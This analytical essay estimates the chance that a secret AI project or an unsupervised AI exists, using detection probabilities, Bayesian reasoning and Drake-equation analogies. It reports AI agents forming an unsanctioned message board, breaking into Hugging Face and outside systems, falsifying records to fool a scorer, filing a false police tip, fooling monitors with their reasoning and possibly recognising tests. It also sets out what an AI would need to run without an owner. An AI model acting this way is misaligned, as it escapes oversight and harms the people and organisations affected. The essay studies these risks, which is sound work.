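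Governments know more than the public, and sometimes learn it much earlier. American officials put a hold on shipments from the server maker Supermicro to a suspicious customer long before an indictment made the case public. Prosecutors allege that the customer was passing on servers worth $2.5 billion. Even so, governments may not have a clear picture. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a very uncertain estimate and expresses the hope that the US government secretly maintains a credible one.

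An intelligence agency that finds a secret AI project might publicise it to embarrass a rival, or say nothing to protect a spy. If the agency has a 90% chance of finding a project and a 50% chance of revealing what it found (both figures are invented), the public has only a 45% chance of hearing about the project from the agency. Anyone outside the agency has to use the 45% figure when estimating whether such a project exists.

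People may be a better source of evidence about a secret AI project than its buildings. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because these may be hard to detect. They expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to work well and to help with a much wider range of questions. For example, an employee can explain what a data centre is for, which can't be learned from a photograph of its roof.

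### Estimates for a covert project under a treaty

The most detailed public estimates for a secret project come from a hypothetical future scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026. *AI 2040* imagines that the United States and China agree to control AI development, and considers whether either could cheat. According to the summary in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips, and a project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

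A commenter on the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of topics for further research, quotes an estimate from a supplement to the scenario. If China began diverting chips a year before the agreement, it could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power (an 80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". That share of today's 20.2 million chips would be about 20,000 to 280,000. The commenter puts the median at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which must be a share of a future stock of more than 100 million. Someone replied that this figure does not yet account for detection.

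A secret AI project could also leave signs that fall short of unambiguous evidence. The United States could strongly suspect such a project, and newspapers could report the suspicion, without any proof that would justify ending a treaty.

The prediction of slow progress rests on the forecasters' estimate that doing research with a tenth of the computing power would make an intelligence explosion about six times slower, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 8. Suppose a leading developer has 10% of the world's chips and a hidden project has 1%. If the same ratio holds for AI research today, the hidden project would need about six years to make the progress its rival makes in one.

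The team reports that "many on our team had different intuitions" about covert projects, that it remains very uncertain, and that more work could greatly improve the analysis. People also disagreed in the public discussion of *AI 2040*. One participant preferred to dismantle the chip industry. A team member worried that a project with 100,000 hidden GPUs might then get close to superintelligence while negotiations dragged on. The participant replied that espionage would have a better than 70% chance of finding such a project. That figure is a guess, and it assumes that the great powers fear AI enough to destroy their own chip factories.

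No such treaty exists today, which affects the estimates. Without inspectors or a register of chips, the same project would be harder to detect. A state would also have less to hide, because it can buy or make chips openly without saying what it does with them. But the treaty would also slow everyone else down, giving a small hidden project time to catch up. Without it, a project with 1% of the world's chips would fall further behind the public frontier every year.

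The estimated chance of success is also weak evidence of whether a state would try. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that China could benefit from signing the agreement and cheating even if its covert project never won, because the agreement would slow the United States.

### Whether a hidden rival could get ahead

Most of the ideas behind modern AI are public. A participant in the *AI 2040* discussion gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google published openly and OpenAI and Anthropic then built on. Published research gives a secret group no advantage over its rivals, who can read it too. To build something better than any public system with fewer chips, the group must keep making its own breakthroughs as thousands of outside researchers catch up. If companies keep their best methods private, the group also has to rediscover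 those methods to match them.

The size of the required breakthrough can be estimated. Parshall uses a figure of 3 for the yearly improvement in the efficiency of AI methods, meaning that the same result takes a third of the computing a year later. A group with 1/n of a leading developer's chips therefore needs methods that are ahead by:

ln(n) / ln(3) years

A secret group with a tenth of the chips would need methods 2.1 years ahead of everyone else's, and one with a hundredth would need a lead of 4.2 years. GCHQ's six-year lead in cryptography required only one good idea, whereas a threefold yearly gain in AI probably comes from a great many.

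The usual reply is that somebody might find a far more efficient way for AI to learn. One commenter on *AI 2040* thinks researchers will probably discover a method that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, but fears that they will publish it, in which case no hidden group would have it to itself. Another participant claims that about 90% of progress in methods depends on large amounts of computing. If so, a small group would struggle to discover such improvements or to benefit from them. Nobody in the discussion explains where the 90% comes from, and it may reflect only the kind of research that large companies do. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog expects unconventional hardware to be millions of times more efficient, but not to catch on before about 2030.

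Gradual efficiency gains matter much more under an absolute threshold than under a relative one. At Parshall's rate, a group two years from now could match Astra with about a ninth of the chips. Its system would probably trail the public models of that time, but it would still meet any fixed definition of general AI that Astra already meets. Detecting every such system would become harder each year.

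Theft is a better reply to the argument from open research, because a thief needs no breakthrough and no training run. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can take up terabytes, but copying them would be trivial for someone with unrestricted access. Sixteen H100 GPUs have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a model of about a terabyte. None of the satellite methods would detect a site that small.

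A stolen model loses its lead quickly, though. If laboratories release their models one to seven months after finishing them, a thief who steals an unreleased model is ahead of the public for a few months at most, unless the thief can improve it, which again takes chips. As an invented example, if somebody steals such a model once every ten years and stays ahead for four months, the stock formula gives about a 3% chance that a stolen model is ahead of public models today. Even a theft every two years would raise that chance to only 15%.

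### Unexplained discoveries, profits and attacks

A hidden AI's actions might reveal it, but each possible effect also has an ordinary explanation. By late 2026, the most common one is that somebody used a public AI system.

People already use ordinary AI to produce many scientific results, and some don't admit that a machine helped them. A brilliant anonymous proof is therefore weak evidence of a hidden AI. It is stronger evidence if the best public models can't find a proof when given the same problem and plenty of time. Even then, the proof is more likely to come from an unreleased model at a known laboratory than from a secret project, because such models almost certainly exist and have already produced famous proofs. A secret project would be the better explanation only if every known laboratory had also tried the problem and failed.

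In financial markets, when many firms use the same AI systems, they should share the gains and then compete them away. An owner with a much better system could keep winning while competitors with the best public models did not. Successful hedge funds also keep beating their competitors and have always guarded their methods, so the size of a project's investments would reveal more than its returns. Pilz and colleagues put the cost of Colossus's hardware at $7 billion. To earn that in one year by beating the market by 20 percentage points, a project would need to invest $35 billion. Brokers, exchanges and regulators would see positions that large, although they might not suspect an AI.

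Ordinary AI use also makes cyberattacks faster, cheaper and more numerous, mostly against weaknesses that defenders already know about. A more advanced hidden AI might instead exploit unknown weaknesses in many unrelated systems within a short time, including weaknesses that public models can't find even when researchers direct them to look. But government hackers have long used unknown weaknesses too. Attacks also expose the attacker, as happened in July when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face. An owner who uses a hidden AI to spy would avoid attacks that are easy to notice, so the absence of such attacks is weak evidence that no such AI exists.

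As public AI improves, strange events become weaker evidence of a hidden AI. Suppose a hidden AI would have a 30% chance of causing some startling event in a given year, and ordinary causes independently have a 1% chance of producing a similar event, as might have been true before modern AI. Seeing such an event would raise the probability that a hidden AI exists from 5% to 62%. If ordinary AI use now produces such an event in half of all years, seeing one raises the probability from 5% to only 6.4%.

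Physical growth would be harder to explain away. In the *AI 2040* discussion, the participant who trusted in espionage argued that a hidden superintelligence would most likely build robots, use them to build better robots, and then make more chips and drones. Satellites would detect this in a world that had given up advanced computing. In the present building boom, another enormous construction site attracts less attention, but somebody still has to supply it with chips and power. The lack of any unexplained industrial growth is therefore good evidence against an AI already transforming production in secret, but weak evidence against one that only writes reports for a ministry.

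### The detection probability by size

The ranges below are judgements about a single secret project that has been running for two years. "Agency" means a capable foreign intelligence service that is actively looking, and "public" means that credible evidence would have reached the press. The last column shows an illustrative 10% prior after updating on the absence of public evidence.

| Size in H100-equivalents | d for an agency | d for the public | 10% prior after public silence |
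|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1–10% | Under 3% | 9.7–10% |
| 1,000 | 5–30% | 1–10% | 9.1–9.9% |
| 10,000 | 30–70% | 3–25% | 7.7–9.7% |
| 100,000 | 70–95% | 15–60% | 4.3–8.6% |
| 1 million | 95–99% | 50–90% | 1.1–5.3% |

Suppose the building that houses a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents has a 40% chance of appearing in public records, a little below the coverage of the largest known systems. If there is then a 30% chance that somebody works out what it is for and convinces others, the building has a 12% chance of exposing the project. Suppose also that reporters trace the chip purchases 25% of the time, as Epoch AI assumes for smuggling, and connect them to a secret AI programme in 40% of those cases, which gives 10%. The third channel is a leak, with an assumed chance of 10%, which lies between the 0.8% and 35% that Grimes's leak rates imply for 1,000 informed staff over two years. If the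 three channels are independent, d is 29%. A government that can silence its press and its staff would weaken all three at once, so the range extends down to 15%.

A project with a million H100-equivalents would need about 1,000 MW, roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and its site would rival the largest in the world. The public would almost certainly know the site existed, but the range stops at 90% because people could still mistake it for an ordinary commercial data centre.

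The lower end of each range applies to a secretive state, and the upper end to a private group in a country with a free press and utilities that ask questions. Neither applies to a secret programme inside a publicly known data centre. Chip counts, satellite images and power readings would all look normal, so leaks would be almost the only way for the public to find out. With 1,000 informed staff, d would be between 1% and 35%, whether the programme used 10,000 chips or a million.

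## AI that acts without its operators' knowledge

People can leak a secret project because they know about it. An unsupervised system may have nobody to leak it, since even the people responsible for it don't know what it is doing. The idea covers three separate claims:

- An AI took actions that nobody noticed at the time.
- An AI has abilities that its developers have not measured.
- An AI runs independently somewhere, without an owner.

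There are documented cases of the first two from 2026, but nobody has publicly documented an advanced AI running independently. News reports of models "escaping" obscure this difference. When OpenAI's agents (models that work through tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face in July, they ran on OpenAI's machines throughout, and OpenAI could switch them off.

### How long unnoticed actions lasted

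The history of the Hugging Face attack began two months earlier. According to OpenAI, on 12 May an agent that lacked a file it needed left a note asking other agents for it. More agents found and added notes, which grew into a message board that nobody had intended. An internal team saw some of this around 26 May. On 27 June an alert led staff to the board again, but on-call staff advised that the tests didn't need to stop. In early July, the incident-response leaders still didn't know that the board existed or why it mattered. They repaired damage that agents had done to an internal system, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

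Agents started a new board the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages and files on it by 13 July. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. On 16 July Hugging Face disclosed a break-in without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, worried that its own data might be affected. Two days later, an alert about separate activity on OpenAI's systems led to the investigation that linked the agents to the break-in. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face recognised two of them as ones it had already replaced.

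OpenAI had traces of the first board in its own records within two weeks, and some of its staff had seen them. The right people took longer to understand what the traces meant. An estimate of d is therefore too high if it assumes that a company will promptly understand whatever its logs contain.

Anthropic's longest known delay was much longer, from January to August. In July it searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did) and found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the affected organisations had noticed. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR to examine, Anthropic found a fourth, which dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The July search had missed it because it left out a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet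 access.

On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a publicly available model, was carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website, posing as someone who might know about an unsolved murder. The site marked the tip as spam and nobody forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October. Two days later the company published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unintended action, some of them on US government websites, and says that the known cases had minimal real-world impact. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia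 police* (2026) reports that the police criticised the company for taking two months to report the tip, though the dates give 81 days, which is closer to three months. Anthropic may have noticed the tip before it told the police, so 81 days is an upper limit on how long the tip went unnoticed.

| What happened in 2026 | Start | Who noticed, and when | Time unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents began the first message board | 12 May | An OpenAI team, about 26 May | About 2 weeks |
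| OpenAI's agents began the second board | 8 July | OpenAI, 19–20 July | 11–12 days |
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | At most 5 days |
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | Anthropic, August | 6–8 months |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false police tip | 18 July | Anthropic, by 7 October | At most 81 days |

These cases show that discovery can take weeks or months, even at companies that keep detailed records. They can't be used to estimate the share of incidents that nobody ever finds, because the table lists only discovered incidents.

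The detection delays are also longer than the time the AI spent acting unnoticed. The test runs behind Anthropic's four break-ins each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the run behind the January incident had been over for months when someone found it. Suppose, for illustration, that ten such incidents happen each year, each lasts 34 hours, and people take two months on average to notice. The stock formula then gives an 81% chance that at least one past incident is still undiscovered today, but only a 3.8% chance that one is in progress. The second figure is the relevant one for estimating whether an unsupervised AI is acting now.

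Even an incident in progress may not involve an AI more advanced than the public ones. Haiku 4.5, for example, was available to anyone. The model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face is a better example of a hidden AI, because only a few OpenAI staff used it and the company never meant to release it. But OpenAI describes it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is already on sale.

### Estimating what nobody has found

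Two reviewers who search the same records independently can estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists use the same method, called capture–recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch and mark some fish, release them, and see what share of a later catch is marked.

Suppose that one reviewer finds 20 incidents and another finds 15, with 10 in common. The second reviewer found 10 of the first one's 20, or half. If the second reviewer is equally good at finding the rest, the 15 are half of all the incidents, so about 30 exist. In general:

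estimated total = (first reviewer's count × second reviewer's count) / number in common

Together the two reviewers found 25 different incidents (20 + 15 − 10), which leaves about five that neither has seen.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers tend to find the same incidents. Suppose there are 60 incidents, 20 easy to spot and 40 hard, and each reviewer finds 90% of the easy ones and 5% of the hard ones. Each then finds 20 incidents on average, about 16 of which the other also finds, and the formula gives a total of about 25. The reviewers have found 24 between them, so they would conclude that they had missed one incident when they had missed 36. Adding reviewers would not bring incidents that left no record into the estimate. The estimate is too high if the reviewers divide the records between them, because they will then have few incidents in common.

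Anthropic's searches are a small real example. After discovering the fourth break-in, the company widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found all four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity. The July search had found three, all of which the wider search also found, so the formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 / 3 = 4 incidents, the same number already found.

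Finding all three of the July incidents again is only mildly reassuring, because a search that catches 60% of incidents would do so 22% of the time. The two searches were also far from independent, since the same company ran both and relied on AI to do much of the reading. Anthropic designed the second search after it knew what the incidents looked like, which makes finding them again less impressive.

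AI reviewers can make the same mistakes as the models they review. When Anthropic tested some of its newer monitors on the old incidents, they missed the most serious one, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository. The monitors had accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing real was at stake. A second monitor that read the same reasoning could easily accept it too.

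Outside reviewers are most useful when they have their own access to the evidence. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, worked from data that OpenAI supplied, and had AI agents do much of the analysis, though they say these agents are often unreliable. They also say their data is missing a small fraction of the relevant activity. In about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record on a small scale. The agents seem to have researched how to do this mainly to fool an automatic scorer, but a falsified record can mislead every reviewer who relies on it.

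Earlier in the year, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 and noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. Its impression was that "there might be other similar behaviors" that remained undetected. This is the same reasoning, but without an estimate of how many incidents were missed. Such an estimate would require METR and Anthropic each to list every incident they found, using the same definition. According to The Decoder, METR has since called on AI companies to log incidents systematically, after documenting dozens across the major companies.

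The unseen remainder may also be growing. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, which lowers d for an unsupervised system.

### Abilities that developers have not measured

Every leading model almost certainly has some ability its developer has never measured, because nobody can test everything. This affects the estimate only if an unmeasured ability would make the model meet the chosen threshold. The model could then count as an advanced AI without anyone hiding it, and even its developer would not know.

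Groups of agents are a likely place to find such abilities. METR found that agents on the message board reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some took risks with their own tasks to gather information for the others. OpenAI had trained the internal model to work with other agents, so some cooperation was expected, but OpenAI had meant to keep these agents isolated from one another. Tests of isolated agents can't measure what hundreds of agents can do together.

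Simple probability can explain part of this effect. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of a useful trick. A test of one agent will almost never reveal it. But if 700 agents work independently and share what they find, there is about a 50% chance that at least one will think of the trick and pass it to the rest. The group can therefore be much more capable than its members' test scores suggest, even though no individual model has changed.

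Models can also pick up habits during training that nobody intended. OpenAI reports that the agents that built the July board had trained while the earlier board was in use. Staff closed the old routes in early July, but within days the agents found a new way to exchange messages.

A developer may also fail to measure what a model is inclined to do, as distinct from what it can do. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour as severe as the Mythos 5 incident. After learning of the incident, the company simulated it, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of trials. A tendency that strong is easy to measure, but Anthropic had missed it because it had never run a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

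More testing may not solve the problem if models recognise tests and behave differently in them. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6 was that this might have weakened the results. If it did, passing the tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that tends to act without its operators' knowledge would often pass too.

Unmeasured abilities make it more likely that a known model is stronger than its scores suggest, but they are weak evidence that it is vastly stronger. Users give public models millions of tasks that no developer thought of, so an ability that shows up in ordinary use should be discovered soon. An ability that appears only when hundreds of agents cooperate for days could stay unknown for much longer, because few customers can afford to try it.

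### An AI running without an owner

A computer virus can run for years on machines whose owners know nothing about it. A leading AI model is much harder to hide, mainly because of its size. To run independently, it would need a copy of its weights, enough computing power to run them, and a way to pay for or steal that power.

| Need | Rough scale | What might reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | About a terabyte, or several | A very large transfer out of the developer's network |
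| Computing power | At least 16 H100s for a one-terabyte model | An odd rental account, or a stolen machine that is slow, hot and expensive to run |
| Money | About $280,000 a year at an illustrative $2 per chip per hour | Identity checks, unusual payments, complaints from customers or victims |

A system running unnoticed inside the developer's own data centre would already have all three. Anthropic's risk report on Opus 4.6 lists "persistent rogue internal deployment" among possible routes to disaster, and METR (2026) reproduces the list in a later review.

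OpenAI's clean-up after the July attack shows how such a system might escape notice. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the internal model's family was shut down. They later discovered another saved version that was receiving little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI gives no sign that the model arranged this, and an ordinary oversight would explain it. But the company overlooked a running model for six days during an urgent search, so a model that drew little attention could run for longer if nobody were searching for it.

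The published judgements mostly concern whether a model would try to run independently. In the same risk report, Anthropic judged that models trained under its current practices were "relatively unlikely" to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. The break-ins did not overturn this judgement, since in September the company assessed the behaviour as reckless but found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight. A model whose only goal is to finish its task has little reason to set itself up elsewhere unless that would help.

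The incidents give mixed evidence on whether a model could operate independently. OpenAI's agents gained access to other organisations' computers and kept it for days, which is a substantial part of what an independent AI would need. But hundreds of them did this together, at OpenAI's expense, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reported that a model had copied its own weights to outside machines. Mythos 5 failed to make even a small purchase when it tried to pay for a phone number during its incident. Leading models can therefore probably meet some of an independent AI's needs for a few days, but nothing in the incidents shows one supporting itself for months.

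Theft is a more plausible route, because a human thief could supply the chips and the money. The thief would then effectively own the stolen copy, so it would count as a secret project unless the thief lost control of it.

Suppose a leading model starts running independently once every 20 years on average, and each one stays undetected for six months, near the longest delay in the table of incidents. The long-run chance that one is running undetected at any moment is about 2.5%. If it must also be ahead of every public model, and that lead lasts four months on average, the chance falls to 1%. If such a model starts running independently only once every 200 years, the chance falls to 0.1%. The six-month figure has some basis in observed delays, but the 20-year and 200-year figures are guesses, because there is no documented case of an independently running AI.

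## How far the answer moves with the assumptions

Estimates for a secret project vary more than those for a runaway AI, because analysts can disagree widely about both the prior and the detection probability, d. Suppose that Anna, Ben and Clara all use the silence formula and assume no false alarms. Their inputs are invented:

| Analyst | Prior | d | Log-odds of the prior | Change from silence | Total | Posterior |
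|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 99% | −2.00 | −2.00 | −4.00 | 0.01% |
| Ben | 10% | 90% | −0.95 | −1.00 | −1.95 | 1.1% |
| Clara | 50% | 30% | 0 | −0.15 | −0.15 | 41% |

Clara's answer is about 4,000 times Anna's, although both have observed the same silence and neither has made an arithmetical mistake.

Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, here to base 10, so odds of 1 to 100 have log-odds of −2. Bayes's theorem multiplies odds, so it adds log-odds. The log-odds of the answer are the log-odds of the prior plus the logarithm of 1 − d, which accounts for the silence. Anna's and Clara's answers are 3.8 units apart, of which 2.0 come from their priors and 1.8 from their views on detection. Anna's answer would rise only to 0.7% if she accepted Clara's d, or to 1% if she accepted Clara's prior instead.

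A very high d is a strong claim, because raising d from 90% to 99% lowers the log-odds by one unit, as much as raising it from zero to 90%.

Anna and Clara may partly be thinking of different projects. A d of 99% is plausible for a spy agency looking for a project with a million H100-equivalents, but it is above the range given earlier for the public, whatever the project's size. Clara's 30% would be plausible for the public's chance of learning about a project with 100,000 H100-equivalents. If both estimated d for that case, it would lie between 15% and 60%. Their answers would then be between 0.4% and 46%, and the largest possible gap would shrink from a factor of 4,000 to about 115. Most of the remaining gap would come from the prior.

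### Why a single best guess for d misleads

Suppose that Ben keeps his 10% prior but now thinks d is probably 99%. Using that figure alone gives a posterior of 0.11%. But he admits a 20% chance that the searchers have misunderstood what to look for, in which case d is only 20%. The average miss probability is:

0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.168

The posterior is then 1.8%, more than 16 times as high. About 95% of the remaining probability of a hidden project comes from the case where detection is poor, even though Ben thought that case unlikely. He can still use a single value of d in the formula, but it has to be the average, 83.2%, not the most likely value.

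The same averaging works for an uncertain prior, but the prior and d can be averaged separately only if they are independent, and they may not be. If advanced AI needs few chips, more groups can build it and each is harder to find. Suppose it is equally likely to need few chips, with a prior of 19% and a d of 20%, or many, with a prior of 1% and a d of 99%. Using the average prior and the average d gives 4.3%, but the correct answer is 7.8%.

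### What carries over from the Drake equation

Astronomers face a similar problem with alien civilisations, which nobody has detected either. The Drake equation estimates how many detectable civilisations the Milky Way contains by multiplying seven factors, including the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life arises, and how long a civilisation stays detectable. Some published estimates are as high as 100 million. The Fermi paradox is the conflict between such estimates and the lack of any sign of aliens.

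Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, argue that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. In their toy example, nine factors multiply to give the chance that a civilisation arises at a given star, and each factor could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the midpoint for all nine gives a chance of 1 in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars would then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it had none would be 3.7 × 10^−44. But when a computer draws each factor at random from its range, 21% of the simulated galaxies are empty.

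*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* then used ranges meant to reflect real scientific uncertainty. The average number of civilisations was 27 million, but the median was 0.32, and the chance that we are alone in the galaxy was 52%. The writer Scott Alexander, quoted in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, uses a coin flip to explain how the average can be so high when we may well be alone. If God makes 10 billion civilisations on heads and none on tails, the average is 5 billion, but an empty sky is unsurprising because it happens half the time.

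The same effect applies to the stock of hidden AIs. If the expected number is 1, the chance of at least one is 63%. If that 1 is an average of two possibilities, with a 90% chance that the expected number is 0.1 and a 10% chance that it is 9.1, the chance of at least one falls to 19%. The effect is small when every plausible expected number is well below 1.

The lack of detections also changes the estimates of the least certain inputs most. In the Drake equation, the failure to find aliens lowered the median estimate of the share of planets with life by a factor of at least 7, but lowered that of the lifetime of civilisations by a factor of about 2 at most. For hidden AIs, suppose that the creation rate is equally likely to be one a year or one a century, that creation has been possible for two years, and that exposure takes a year on average. The chance that a hidden AI exists is then 29%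 before accounting for the lack of detections. Accounting for it lowers the chance of the high creation rate from 50% to 25%, which lowers the chance of a hidden AI to 15%.

The method adds much less when the question is whether a single event will happen. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* applies it to the risk that an out-of-control AI permanently disempowers humanity. Its author asked 42 people for the probability of each of six steps towards that outcome. One respondent dated the invention of general AI to the past and explained that this was not a mistake. Multiplying typical answers for the six steps gave 18.7%. The author then drew one answer at random for each step and repeated this 5,000 times. The geometric mean of the resulting odds was equivalent to a probability of 1.6%.

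Commenters on *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* correctly objected that the overall probability is the ordinary average of the 5,000 results, about 9.7%. With enough random draws, this average equals the product of the average answers for the six steps, so the draws were unnecessary. Likewise, if a secret project has to pass four independent steps, the probability that it passes all four depends only on the average probability for each step, however uncertain each one is.

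The author's better defence of distributions is that they show what is worth finding out. Someone whose house has a yearly fire risk of either 1% or 50%, depending on who did the wiring, should find out who did it. Similarly, learning the true d would change Ben's 1.8% to either 0.11% or 8.2%.

The choice of distribution can matter as much as the decision to use one. Sandberg and colleagues gave the rate at which life arises a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude, and much of their result depends on this. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, they find a 41% chance that we are alone in the galaxy. When a critic re-ran the model with a much narrower range for the origin of life, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe fell from 38% to almost zero. The critic also objected that several of the factors are fractions, which cannot exceed one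 but can be arbitrarily small, so greater uncertainty about them tends to make civilisations look rarer.

The estimate for a hidden AI depends most on the largest plausible miss probabilities. The table keeps Ben's 10% prior and spreads his uncertainty about the miss probability in several ways. "Evenly" means that each tenfold range is equally likely.

| Miss probability | Average | Posterior |
|---|---|---|
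| Exactly 1% | 1% | 0.11% |
| Spread evenly from 0.01% to 10% | 1.4% | 0.16% |
| Spread evenly from 0.000001% to 100% | 5.4% | 0.6% |
| Spread evenly from 0.01% to 100% | 10.9% | 1.2% |

Extending the bottom of the range from 0.01% to 0.000001% only halves the answer, but lowering the top from 100% to 10% divides it by more than seven. So Ben's estimate depends more on whether detection could fail almost completely than on how good it is at its best.

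### The chance that the whole model is wrong

A distribution covers only the possibilities that the analyst has thought of. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a risk calculation gives the probability of an event only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is:

P(event) = P(event | sound) × P(sound) + P(event | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the full probability is just over one in a million, and almost all of it comes from the case where the argument is flawed.

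A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Physics has had serious errors too. In 1999, physicists calculated that the chance of a particle collider at Brookhaven destroying the Earth by creating "strange matter" was below 2 in a billion per year. Their argument took about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of error overall. The collider had been running for five years when two other researchers found a flaw in the reasoning. Nobody could have known in advance that the corrected estimate would be even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year.

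*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a physicist spoke of a probability below 10^−40 that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. It also cites the physicist Lisa Randall's remark that a prediction of low risk means nothing if its assumptions are much more uncertain.

Suppose all three analysts allow a 5% chance that the model is flawed and, if it is flawed, a 2% chance that a secret project exists. Anna's answer rises from 0.01% to 0.11%, Ben's stays at about 1.1%, and Clara's falls from 41% to 39%. An error could also make the true probability lower, but a tiny estimate has far more room above it than below. To defend 0.01%, Anna would have to argue that the chance of a flaw, multiplied by the chance of a project given a flaw, is well below 1 in 10,000.

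Anna's model could have ordinary flaws. For example, she might have counted silence in both the prior and d, or assumed that every secret project needs a large data centre. If she has already allowed for poor detection when averaging d, she should not count it again as a model error.

If the model is flawed, the probability of a secret project is hard to estimate, because some of the model's possible flaws are unknown. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes this objection to a model of human survival with four layers of protection against dangerous AI. If each layer has a 50% chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed, the chance of disaster is 6.25%. Adding a catch-all layer for unknown protections, also with a 50% chance of failing, halves this to 3.1%. If the catch-all contains four separate protections, each with a 50% chance of failing, the figure falls to 0.39%.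 Grossi concludes that there is no sensible basis for giving the catch-all a number or even a range, so the final probability should be stated only as conditional on it.

The same objection applies to the 2% above, which has no data behind it, but it weakens Anna's answer more than Clara's. With a 5% chance of a flaw, replacing the 2% with 20% would raise Anna's answer to about 1%, but Clara's only from 39% to 40%.

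Ord and colleagues recommend combining independent arguments, since one may hold if another fails. The silence formula and the stock formula share their inputs, so they are not independent, even if they give similar answers. An estimate of d from chip records and another from leak rates would be closer to independent.

### One number, a range or a set of priors

A single number is the easiest result to use, and anyone who has to act on the estimate needs one. The main objection is that it doesn't show how little evidence may support it. Ben's 1.1%, for example, looks as reliable as a 1.1% failure rate measured on 10,000 machines.

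A range, such as 0.01% to 41%, shows how much the analysts disagree but not which values are more plausible. Readers may settle on the middle, about 20%, which none of the three analysts believes. The range also depends on who was asked. Adding an analyst with a 90% prior and Clara's d would raise the top to 86% without any new evidence.

The third option is imprecise probability, which represents an opinion by a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares this set to a committee. Each member has exact probabilities and updates them by Bayes's theorem, and the committee's opinion is the set of all its members' probabilities. If the members' priors run from 1% to 50% and they agree on a d of 90%, silence changes their range to 0.1% to 9.1%. The set preserves the link between each answer and its assumptions, which a bare range does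 not.

This approach fails if the committee tries to represent complete ignorance. If it includes every prior from zero to 100%, the posteriors also run from zero to 100%, whatever the evidence. Even with a d of 99%, a member who starts at 99.99% will still be at 99% after silence. The committee therefore has to exclude extreme priors, and choosing the cutoff is another judgement.

New evidence can also widen the committee's range of estimates, which philosophers call dilation. Suppose every member gives a secret project a 10% chance, and then a country's AI researchers stop publishing. Some members think this is three times as likely if there is a project. Others think it is three times as likely if there isn't, perhaps because the country's AI programme has lost its funding. The first group's estimate rises to 25%, and the second group's falls to 3.6%. If the researchers had kept publishing,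 the estimates would also have separated, but in the opposite directions. Strangely, the members know in advance that they will disagree whatever they learn.

The main objection to imprecise probability concerns decisions. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, imagines somebody who is offered two bets on the same claim, one straight after the other:

- Bet A loses $10 if the claim is true and wins $15 if it is false.
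- Bet B wins $15 if the claim is true and loses $10 if it is false.

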